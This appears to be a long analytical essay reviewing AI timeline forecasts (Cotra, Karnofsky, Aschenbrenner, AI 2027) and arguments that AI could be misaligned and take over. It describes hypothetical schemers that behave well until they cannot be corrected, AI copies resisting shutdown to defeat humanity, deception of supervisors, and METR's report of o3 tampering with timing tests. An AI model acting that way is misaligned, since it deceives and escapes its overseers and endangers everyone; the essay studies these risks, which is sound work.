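Together, these rates give the growth of *effective computation*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Aschenbrenner later based his forecast on the same quantity. By Alexander's account, the forecasters expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The difference matters because, on Cotra's middle anchors, training transformative AI would take something like 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a trillion times the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> that GPT-3 took in 2020.

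| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| With the rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra's source study | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| With only the rate of algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| With all the rates corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Crox reran Davidson's full model and got 2030. In the simple version, correcting only the algorithms gives a date within a year or so of the date from correcting everything.

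Cotra's source study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, arguing that image recognition was narrow and well understood, so researchers could improve it more easily than general intelligence. As the table shows, using the 16-month figure unchanged would have corrected only part of the error. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and is slowest on tasks where the easy gains have already been made. Matching an old program was one of those tasks, as Christiano's chess results might have suggested.

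The biological part of the method mattered least. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the one closest to a human brain working for hours or days hardly changes the date. Errors in the estimate of the brain's computation also have little effect. Cotra estimated that a system needing ten times as much computation to run would need about a hundred times as much to train. At the growth rate she and Davidson expected, developers would make up that difference in less than four years. This is a small error in a forecast that reaches decades ahead, whereas the error from a wrong growth rate increases every year.

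Some critics had anticipated this problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper, though his main complaint was about Moore's Law. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra should have used a range of possible rates instead of fixed ones, which would have given early dates more probability. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the middle of current forecasts.

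Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but the new method he expected had not appeared by the time Alexander wrote. Alexander credits him for reasoning that AI would come early either because existing methods worked quickly or because somebody found better ones. This reasoning is sound but is little help in choosing a date, which Yudkowsky declined to do.

For forecasters, Cotra's method has held up better than its conclusion. Because she stated each assumption separately, others could find and replace the wrong one, which they could not do with a hunch. However, the corrected model has only been shown to agree with what many people in the field now expect. If transformative AI does not arrive around 2030, the error may be in the anchors or in the assumption that computation is the main obstacle.

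### Forecasts in late 2026

In February 2026 Alexander described a debate in which forecasts for transformative AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. Many AI researchers now expect it near the early end of that range. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

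Such dates are hard to compare because forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Suppose AI surpassed the best researchers and programmers in 2032 but could not match a leading trial lawyer or diplomat until 2050. PASTA, which requires automating only science and technology, would have arrived 18 years before AI that could do every desk job. A gap that long would surprise anyone who expects automated research to cause explosive progress, since few desk jobs should then remain beyond AI's abilities for another two decades.

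None of the dates in Karnofsky's forecast has arrived, so his probabilities cannot yet be checked. But anyone whose median estimate for transformative AI is earlier than 2036 believes it has more than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then, a higher probability than Karnofsky could sympathise with in 2021.

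## The Cold Takes case that AI could be misaligned and take over

Karnofsky's claims about growth and dates do not by themselves imply a bad outcome, and in the 2021 series he left most of the argument for danger to a guest post by Ajeya Cotra. It is the sixth of the twelve pieces on his roadmap and the only one wholly about misalignment. His own account fills part of the post on PASTA. There he points out that nobody can look inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and find a rule such as "Try not to lose my queen". If developers trained PASTA in a similar way, it might pick up an aim they never noticed. For example, a system that was rewarded for gaining control of more electricity might start seeking electricity for its own sake. The Cold Takes summary of the series has one sentence on misalignment.

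The guest post, Cotra's (2021) *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, also came late, on 21 September, a week after the series closed. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, had already asked readers to weigh caution about misaligned AI against the wish to get ahead of competitors. Anyone following the blog as it appeared therefore met that choice before the fullest explanation of why caution might be necessary.

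This order let people who found hostile machines silly take the rest of the series seriously. But describing high stakes without a clear danger can encourage recklessness. If the first country to automate research gains centuries of progress in a few years, readers may conclude that their own country should hurry. In the Cold Takes guide to his AI writing, Karnofsky argues against this conclusion because of misalignment, which could mean catastrophe for everyone if AI development moves too fast. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, he writes that many people found the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild", and that he wanted to make it feel real in a new set of posts, the first of which appeared in 2022.

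### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child must use only interviews and work trials to hire someone who will run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would. Some applicants are *saints*, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are *sycophants*, who will do whatever pleases the child now, or *schemers*, who want the company for themselves.

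None of the obvious tests would let the child tell the candidates apart. If the child asks for a business plan, the most convincing one may be terrible. If the child picks whoever makes the decisions an eight-year-old would, the company will probably fail. A long trial doesn't help much either, because a sycophant can make the results look good and a schemer can behave perfectly until the job is secure.

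The argument also works without the child analogy. Training adjusts a neural network to raise its score, which depends only on behaviour, so networks that work in very different ways can get the same score. Cotra illustrates this with "thneebs", an invented kind of object. Someone who has seen only red thneebs of one shape will probably identify the next one by its shape, but a neural network will more often use colour. Both rules fit every example so far, so training doesn't show which one the network has learned.

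Aims could be ambiguous in the same way. A system that gives financial advice and earns approval when customers make money might learn to seek the approval itself, becoming a sycophant that would put customers into a fraud that appears to pay well. A system that designs drugs might come to value understanding physics and chemistry, because early in training more understanding nearly always led to better drugs. If it later recognised that it was in training and that people would correct this curiosity, it would have a reason to become a schemer, behaving like a saint until people could no longer correct it. Richard Ngo and colleagues make much the same case for machine-learning researchers in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, arguing that AGI trained like today's best models could learn to deceive for reward and to seek power.

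This version is stronger than Urban's story of Turry, the handwriting machine, because it doesn't depend on a programmer typing in a badly chosen goal. But the analogy makes the conclusion seem more certain than the argument does. Job applicants arrive with their motives already formed, whereas training forms an AI system's motives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that developers are in effect raising the adults they hire, and might notice a bad tendency while a system is still weak. Developers can also copy a system, run it through thousands of situations and examine its connections, none of which a child can do to an applicant. The story also doesn't indicate how common each type of applicant is.

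The analogy is too reassuring in one respect. Another commenter pointed out that a saint with a slightly mistaken idea of people's interests could also cause a catastrophe, and the analogy leaves out this possibility.

Cotra says the analogy isn't perfect and sets out the disagreements behind it. Optimists doubt that trained systems will have long-term goals, and expect honest systems to be the easiest for training to find. They also think AI systems could police one another, and that researchers will get plenty of practice on weaker systems. Pessimists expect schemers to be the easiest to find and to cooperate with each other. They think there may be only a couple of years between the first real schemers and systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future. Cotra calls her own view "fairly unstable" but gives the pessimists' view significant weight.

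### The copies calculation

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems tried to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they might. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers, including Urban, had relied on a superintelligence with powers no human could match. Karnofsky argues that systems about as capable as people would be enough, because there could be so many of them.

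He assumes that training the first such system takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 317 million years,

or 317 million copies for a year each. The arithmetic is right. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

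The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two inputs. Karnofsky chose figures to suit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that a later date would give a larger number, which is true with Cotra's middle estimates. But his running cost is a hundredth of the 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second that she used for a transformative system. Using her figure instead, and changing nothing else, leaves about three million copies, which is more than the number of people in the American armed forces but hardly enough to rival humanity.

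| Assumptions | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million |
| His training figure with Cotra's running cost | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.2 million |
| Cotra's medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 95 billion |
| His running cost with much cheaper training | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 32,000 |

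The last row matters because better algorithms are the main reason forecasters have brought their dates forward. If algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train AI but not to run it, AI arrives sooner but the hardware that trained it can run fewer copies. The owner could still buy more hardware, so the calculation supports Karnofsky's general point that AI workers could multiply quickly, but not any particular number.

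He answers the objection that people could switch the computers off by arguing that a large population of AI systems would probably find ways to prevent this, though he admits that the details are speculative. He also expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

Karnofsky thinks anyone who accepts all this should already be worried, before asking why AI would attack. That seems half right. Most countries have an army that could overthrow the government, and it makes sense to take great care to keep it loyal. But knowing how strong the army is doesn't help much in judging how likely a coup is.

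The copies would also have to work together, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has argued that corporations, too, have goals and abilities beyond any one person's, yet have not taken over the world. A reader replying to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* answered that copies of one system could cooperate far more coherently than corporations, which are full of internal disorder. Identical copies would have identical tendencies, but they would have different aims if each wanted a high score on its own task. They might still strike a bargain, as Karnofsky suggests, but somebody would have to show that a bargain against humans was the likely one.

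### Why a trained system might aim at control

In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky uses "aim" in a modest sense. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in that it calculated which moves would lead there, without wanting anything. Similarly, an assistant told to buy a great television at a great price might choose which emails to send, web pages to visit and payments to make, and its options could include misleading a seller.

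He then explains how honest developers might reward deception by accident. Suppose a person marks an AI system's answers to 1,000 questions and is wrong about 30 of them. A system that always tells the truth gets 970 good marks, while one that says whatever the marker believes gets all 1,000. Training that raises the score will therefore favour the second system. A panel of experts could reduce the mistakes by checking some answers, but training would then favour whatever convinces the panel.

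Karnofsky next argues that a system could achieve almost any ambitious aim more easily if it controlled the world and nobody could switch it off. He admits some exceptions, such as the aim of sitting in a chair for five minutes. In a footnote, he suggests why modest aims might not last. A system whose only aim was to double its computing power would stop being useful once it had done so, and people would replace it. After many rounds of this, the systems still in use might be those with aims too large to satisfy. The idea is ingenious, but developers could just as well replace a failed system with one that does what they ask. Karnofsky himself found this part of the post less convincing than the rest.

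Karnofsky concludes that disaster is more likely than not if certain strong assumptions hold. Powerful AI must arrive soon, through trial-and-error training, in a world much like that of 2022. Developers must push it to be ever more ambitious and do nothing specific about the danger. He acknowledges that there is "an awful lot going on in those assumptions".

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also by Grace, disputes that useful AI systems must pursue their aims relentlessly. A system could do valuable work through a loose collection of habits, as many people do, without pushing the world towards a single outcome. She also doubts that a slightly wrong aim has to be disastrous, since image generators draw convincing faces although nobody wrote down exactly what a face is. The usual reply is that drawing an ordinary face is easy compared with finding the most face-like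 image possible, which may not look human. That reply matters only if AI systems push their aims to extremes, which is the point in dispute. In *Where I'm at with AI risk*, a reader who accepts that AI is dangerous expects systems trained on human writing to have goals that are "fuzzy, complex and constrained", like people's.

Neither side could settle this from theory. Karnofsky shows that training can reward the wrong thing, but it is a much stronger claim that training can give an AI a wrong aim that lasts for years and extends to the whole world.

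### Four difficulties in testing for safety

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky gives four reasons why testing AI systems might not be like testing cars. He wishes it were, since a test crash gives a good idea of what would happen in a real one.

| Karnofsky's name for it | What a good test result leaves open | What he thinks might help |
|---|---|---|
| The Lance Armstrong problem | Whether the system behaves well or hides its misconduct, as the cyclist hid his doping | Reading the network's internal workings; stronger supervision and random audits |
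| The King Lear problem | Whether it will still behave well once it has power over people | Training on simulated chances to seize power |
| The lab mice problem | Whether findings about weak systems apply to stronger ones | Deliberately building systems that show early forms of the behaviour |
| The first contact problem | What systems far beyond human ability would do | No specific remedy |

The King Lear problem is the hardest to solve with more testing. A regulator can test a car on a real road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, later returned to this problem in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that theories about a complicated system often fail the first time it runs in fundamentally new conditions,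 and that with AI, everyone's lives would depend on that first attempt.

Soares had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and thought it left out something important. In *Truth and Advantage*, he argues that deceiving people is sometimes the best way to reach a goal, and that this is a fact about the world and not a fault in the machine. To prevent deception, developers would have to make that fact false, or stop the system from noticing it or acting on it. He compares this to hiding the shape of the Earth. A weak system will believe flat-Earth pamphlets, but one that learns trigonometry and compares shadows in two cities will eventually work out that the Earth is round. He thinks no test could prevent this, because the skills that reveal the unwanted truth also make the system useful.

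This is a good argument against keeping a capable system ignorant. It is a weaker argument against teaching the system restraint, since many people know they could profit from a lie and don't tell it. Soares replies that scruples learned in one setting can fail when a problem looks different, but he offers his comparison between noticing truths and exploiting advantages "without much defense".

### Three hopes and some luck

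In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky describes three ways the problem might be solved. Researchers might learn to read a network's workings well enough to detect deception. He gave this about an even chance if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Developers might build limited systems, for example ones trained to write the code a particular person would write instead of whatever code achieves a goal. Or they might use some AI systems to check others, for example by rewarding one system only for finding security flaws that another could exploit.

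Each hope has an obvious weakness. Systems might learn to disguise their internal workings, limited systems would probably be less useful than unlimited ones, and the checkers might side with the systems they check. Karnofsky did not try to estimate the overall risk, but said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90.

Karnofsky was more hopeful in *Success without dignity*, a 2023 essay answering Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He gave humanity more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought that aligning systems of roughly human ability might be easy, and that these systems could then help with the harder task of aligning stronger ones. He also wrote that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up, so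 careless handling of AI would not guarantee disaster.

He considered three objections: AI might pass human ability too quickly, human-level ability might bring dangerous aims with it, and a few misaligned systems could do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He thought each less than 50 per cent likely, but together they are more serious. If each had a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was right would be 78 per cent. Any overlap between them would lower that figure.

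Part of his optimism came from how developers trained models at the time. They used huge amounts of human writing and only a little reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that could reward deception. He guessed that this would get worse, and developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, including on long tasks where they reward only the final result.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

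Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that it was not entirely clear whether anyone could train an AI system to deceive its supervisors, even on purpose. He also gave a hypothetical example in which an AI asked to speed up a website falsifies the loading times instead. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported very similar behaviour. When METR gave OpenAI's o3 model programs to speed up, the model sometimes tampered with the timing. When asked, it could also say that this was not what the user wanted. This confirms that training can reward the wrong thing and that a model can understand a request without following its intent, but cheating on a task is still very different from pursuing a lasting plan to gain power.

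In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR judged the risk to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Limited capabilities offer only temporary protection, so future claims of low risk will have to depend more on safeguards. Karnofsky has a professional interest in such judgements because, according to Clearer Thinking, he helps design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing these risks.

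## Situational Awareness and its extrapolation of AI progress to 2027

Karnofsky gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Three years later, in June 2024, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He hoped to reach investors and officials as well as the general public. In the last essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he discussed the few hundred people, mostly inside AI companies, who he thought understood what was about to happen.

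In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner first extrapolates AI progress to 2027, then argues that AI would automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. The next four essays cover the problems this would raise: paying for and powering the computers, protecting the technology from spies, controlling systems smarter than their makers, and staying ahead of China. He then predicts that the American government will take over AI development, and ends by considering the possibility that these predictions are right.

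### Counting orders of magnitude

The central calculation is in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures growth in effective computation, which Cotra's forecast also uses, in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase and half an OOM is about threefold, so adding OOMs means multiplying the increases. He assumes that models will keep getting more capable with each OOM.

Aschenbrenner starts with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train GPT-2 and between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-4, an increase he counts as 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He infers that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1 to 2 OOMs, partly because OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its release as it had for the much weaker GPT-3. After GPT-4, he expects computing power and algorithms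 each to contribute about half an OOM a year.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective computation | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

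*Situational Awareness* compares AI's abilities to those of students at different ages. It predicts another jump as large as the one from preschooler to bright high-school student, which would take AI past people with doctorates.

The best guess in Situational Awareness is a 100,000-fold increase in four years, which is higher than its own trend implies. Half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from each of two sources adds up to 4 OOMs, or a 10,000-fold increase. The higher figure requires 3 OOMs from computing power, which Situational Awareness calls only plausible. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was also unusually large, because OpenAI moved from a small experiment to a whole data centre between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and gained 2 OOMs in about a year. If the trend holds, the jump in the four years after GPT-4 should be smaller than in the four years before it.

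"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer maths problems immediately, and they did much better once they could work step by step. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent by itself and 14 to 23 per cent inside a program that helped it plan and check its work.

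Aschenbrenner thought the largest remaining gain would come from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equalled a few minutes of thought, and millions would equal months. He also wanted models to operate a computer as people do and to learn a company's business as a new employee does. His total included no figure for gains of this kind, which he called "unhobbling", although his forecast of an AI remote worker depended on them.

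In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he expects AGI either this decade or possibly not for a long time. Companies can go from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 billion only once, and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. After the early 2030s, budgets could not grow much faster than the economy. A forecaster who is unsure how many OOMs AGI requires should therefore put much of the probability on the years when OOMs are being added quickly. This is a good argument about the most likely date, but it gives no reason to think the OOMs available this decade will be enough.

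### From automated researchers to a government project

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI would have to automate only one job, AI research, which people already do entirely on computers. He estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company. If these automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, one year would bring ten years of progress, or 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He later reprints Urban's drawing of the stick figure standing where the line turns upwards.

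Aschenbrenner assumes that roughly a million times more effort would make research only ten times faster, because researchers need computing power for experiments. He credits his friend James Bradbury with the best version of the objection that computing power will hold research back. Bradbury's argument is that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and did not know the companies' unpublished methods. He also expects automated researchers to waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and poor choices could cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His tenfold speed-up is at the top of that range, though he expects further savings from testing ideas on small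 models.

Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker. He estimates that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If the next hundredfold gain let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and it needed only ten times as many to maintain the pace, progress would speed up. But by his own estimate, computing power also grows about a hundredfold in four years. If the extra experiments this allowed produced some of the past gains, he has overestimated the researchers' contribution, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than he calculates.

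Aschenbrenner offers a more gradual schedule in case full automation of AI research takes longer. AI would speed up the research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, and by a factor of at least 3 a year later, when it could do more than 90 per cent of the work. Superintelligence would follow in 2028 or 2029.

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* then extends the trend in computing power to the clusters, or linked groups of chips, that companies use for training.

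| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Its power | World investment in AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

He argues that such sums have precedents. An investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would be about 3 per cent of American output, well above the 0.4 per cent that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached at their peak. But British railway investors spent a total of about 40 per cent of one year's national output during the 1840s.

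Anyone who stole a finished AI model would avoid the expense of developing it. The model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, and in *Lock Down the Labs* Aschenbrenner warned that companies guarded these files no better than ordinary start-ups guarded theirs. He worried even more about algorithmic secrets, which an employee could pass on in a short conversation and which he thought could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

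Aschenbrenner says that controlling AI systems smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that controlling them could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. He argues that security matters for safety because it protects America's lead. Developers with a lead of a year or two could stop to investigate a warning sign, but they would feel unable to if their lead were only a month or two.

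In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner concludes that the government will run the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He compares leaving it to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects officials to ignore the danger at first, as they did with Covid in February 2020, then act suddenly and on an enormous scale. Companies might keep their names and work under contract, as Boeing does for the military. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also supports government control, arguing that elected governments have long experience of controlling armies and that the AI companies' special boards failed their first test.

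### Objections and replies

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected to Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to students of different ages. Models have invented cases for a legal brief and recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, mistakes a teenager would not make, yet they can write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which is beyond most teenagers. Aschenbrenner had admitted that the comparison was flawed, and blamed most of the gaps on hobbling. A deeper problem is that he measures a model's inputs in orders of magnitude (OOMs) but its abilities in school years. Even if 5 OOMs separate a preschooler from a high-school student, nobody knows how many separate the student from a good researcher.

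Kannegieter also wrote that language models cannot reason, citing GPT-4's failures at multiplying long numbers. That objection no longer holds, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. His objection that models make up facts was stronger. Leading models still do this, and it matters more when an AI system works alone for hours and builds on its own mistakes.

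Aschenbrenner himself raised the shortage of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web, with duplicates removed, held only about 30 trillion. He guessed that companies would find a way round this, as Google DeepMind had when AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then from millions of games against itself. Kannegieter replied that this was faith, because every game of Go has a clear winner and most real tasks do not. Developers have since made rapid progress by training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. That supports both Aschenbrenner's optimism and Kannegieter's point that other kinds of work would be harder.

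Electricity supply is a harder limit to overcome. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI would need as much power in 2030 as the whole United States now generates. He calculates that about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel a 100-gigawatt cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. Building the turbines would be harder. He calls the remaining barriers, permits and climate commitments, "entirely self-made", but people can keep such barriers in place for years.

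Situational Awareness moves quickly from AI's performance on exams to its performance in jobs. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while an employee has to identify the problem, ask the right colleagues and notice when the instructions are wrong. Aschenbrenner replies that GPT-4 resembled a clever recruit five minutes into a new job. He expected companies to gain little from half-capable systems, which are hard to fit into existing work, and then a great deal from AI workers that could simply join the staff. This could explain why economic benefits arrive late, but it also makes it hard to treat their absence as evidence against his forecast.

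Other critics disliked the framing as a race with China. amerex, in *The AI guys meet national security*, called much of the series a restatement of the old idea of a technological singularity and found parts of it disturbing. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years could justify almost anything, and gave the red scares and the Vietnam War as examples. Even ten more years would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments. Aschenbrenner thinks the time for safety would come from a large American lead. But he also writes that China's government had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and his widely read call for America to win the race could alert it.

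Aschenbrenner's investment fund is another reason to read his forecast with care. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. He also mentions a large bet on the chip maker Nvidia in early 2023. An investor who is wrong loses money, so the fund is some evidence that he believes his forecast. But AI shares can rise because people expect AGI, whether or not it comes, and he helped encourage that expectation.

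### The forecasts in late 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and spending figures support this. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending that year, according to Fortune, after spending about $410 billion in 2025. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, but many other companies were building too. The increase would be about 1.8-fold in a year, close to the doubling Aschenbrenner had assumed.

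Aschenbrenner was less accurate about how companies would use the chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be only 2.5 to 12.5 times the estimates for GPT-4, while Aschenbrenner's trend implies about 30 times by 2026. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. The world's AI computing capacity had increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), but companies also need it for experiments and for serving customers.

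OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict unfamiliar text before any further training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. OpenAI admits it used a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement distorts the shape of the graph. If the figures are right, most of OpenAI's progress for more than two years came from the part of the forecast that Aschenbrenner had not counted in OOMs, and little came from the part he had. Prediction scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

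Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for anticipating reasoning models. He had written that algorithms and unhobbling together might account for most of the gains, and that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their own errors over long chains of thought. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index of the best models' abilities to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning.

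He forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would complete, on its own, projects that take a person weeks. The leading models of late 2026 could often manage about a day of software work. Two working weeks is ten times as long, or a little over three doublings. From 2019 to early 2025, the length of task that AI agents could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI found that this pace rose by 40 per cent in late 2024, which implies a doubling about every five months. At that rate, AI would reach two-week tasks in spring 2028, a few months later than he forecast. This estimate applies only to software, which is among the easiest kinds of work to check automatically.

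Aschenbrenner's clearest success so far is his schedule for automated research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress more than 1.5 times as fast. Aschenbrenner's gradual schedule puts the speedup for this period at 1.5 to 2 times.

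AI research is still some way from full automation. Anthropic calculated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw nothing that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check this finding, on which the next step in Aschenbrenner's argument depends.

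The forecast about stolen secrets is hard to judge, because a successful theft may never become public. War on the Rocks warned in 2025 that American AI companies were still open to theft and sabotage, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that their data centres depend on Chinese components that an adversary could tamper with. Aschenbrenner also expected China to be stuck without American breakthroughs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. In late 2026, Chinese developers were some months behind the leaders, whereas he had thought a gap of years was possible if American companies kept their secrets.

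No government project had begun by then. A congressional commission on China recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project in November 2024, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a federal push for the laboratories that built the atomic bomb to work with AI companies. But the Trump administration had encouraged those companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat. Aschenbrenner's predicted period for the project runs until 2028, but he had expected attitudes in Washington to be changing by now and companies to be moving toward a merger.

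### AI 2027 and Amodei's essays

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turned a similar forecast into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In the story, a fictional company automates programming in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Readers choose between an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow down in time. The dates made the scenario vivid and easy to check. The team also published the model behind the dates, and a critic who writes as titotal found a serious weakness in it. In one version, each doubling of the length of task AI can do takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together fit into 50 months, however short the tasks are at the start, so present abilities hardly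 affect the date. The team corrected some errors and in December 2025 released a new model that put automated programming about three years later. But Mowshowitz puts METR's later finding several months ahead of the original scenario.

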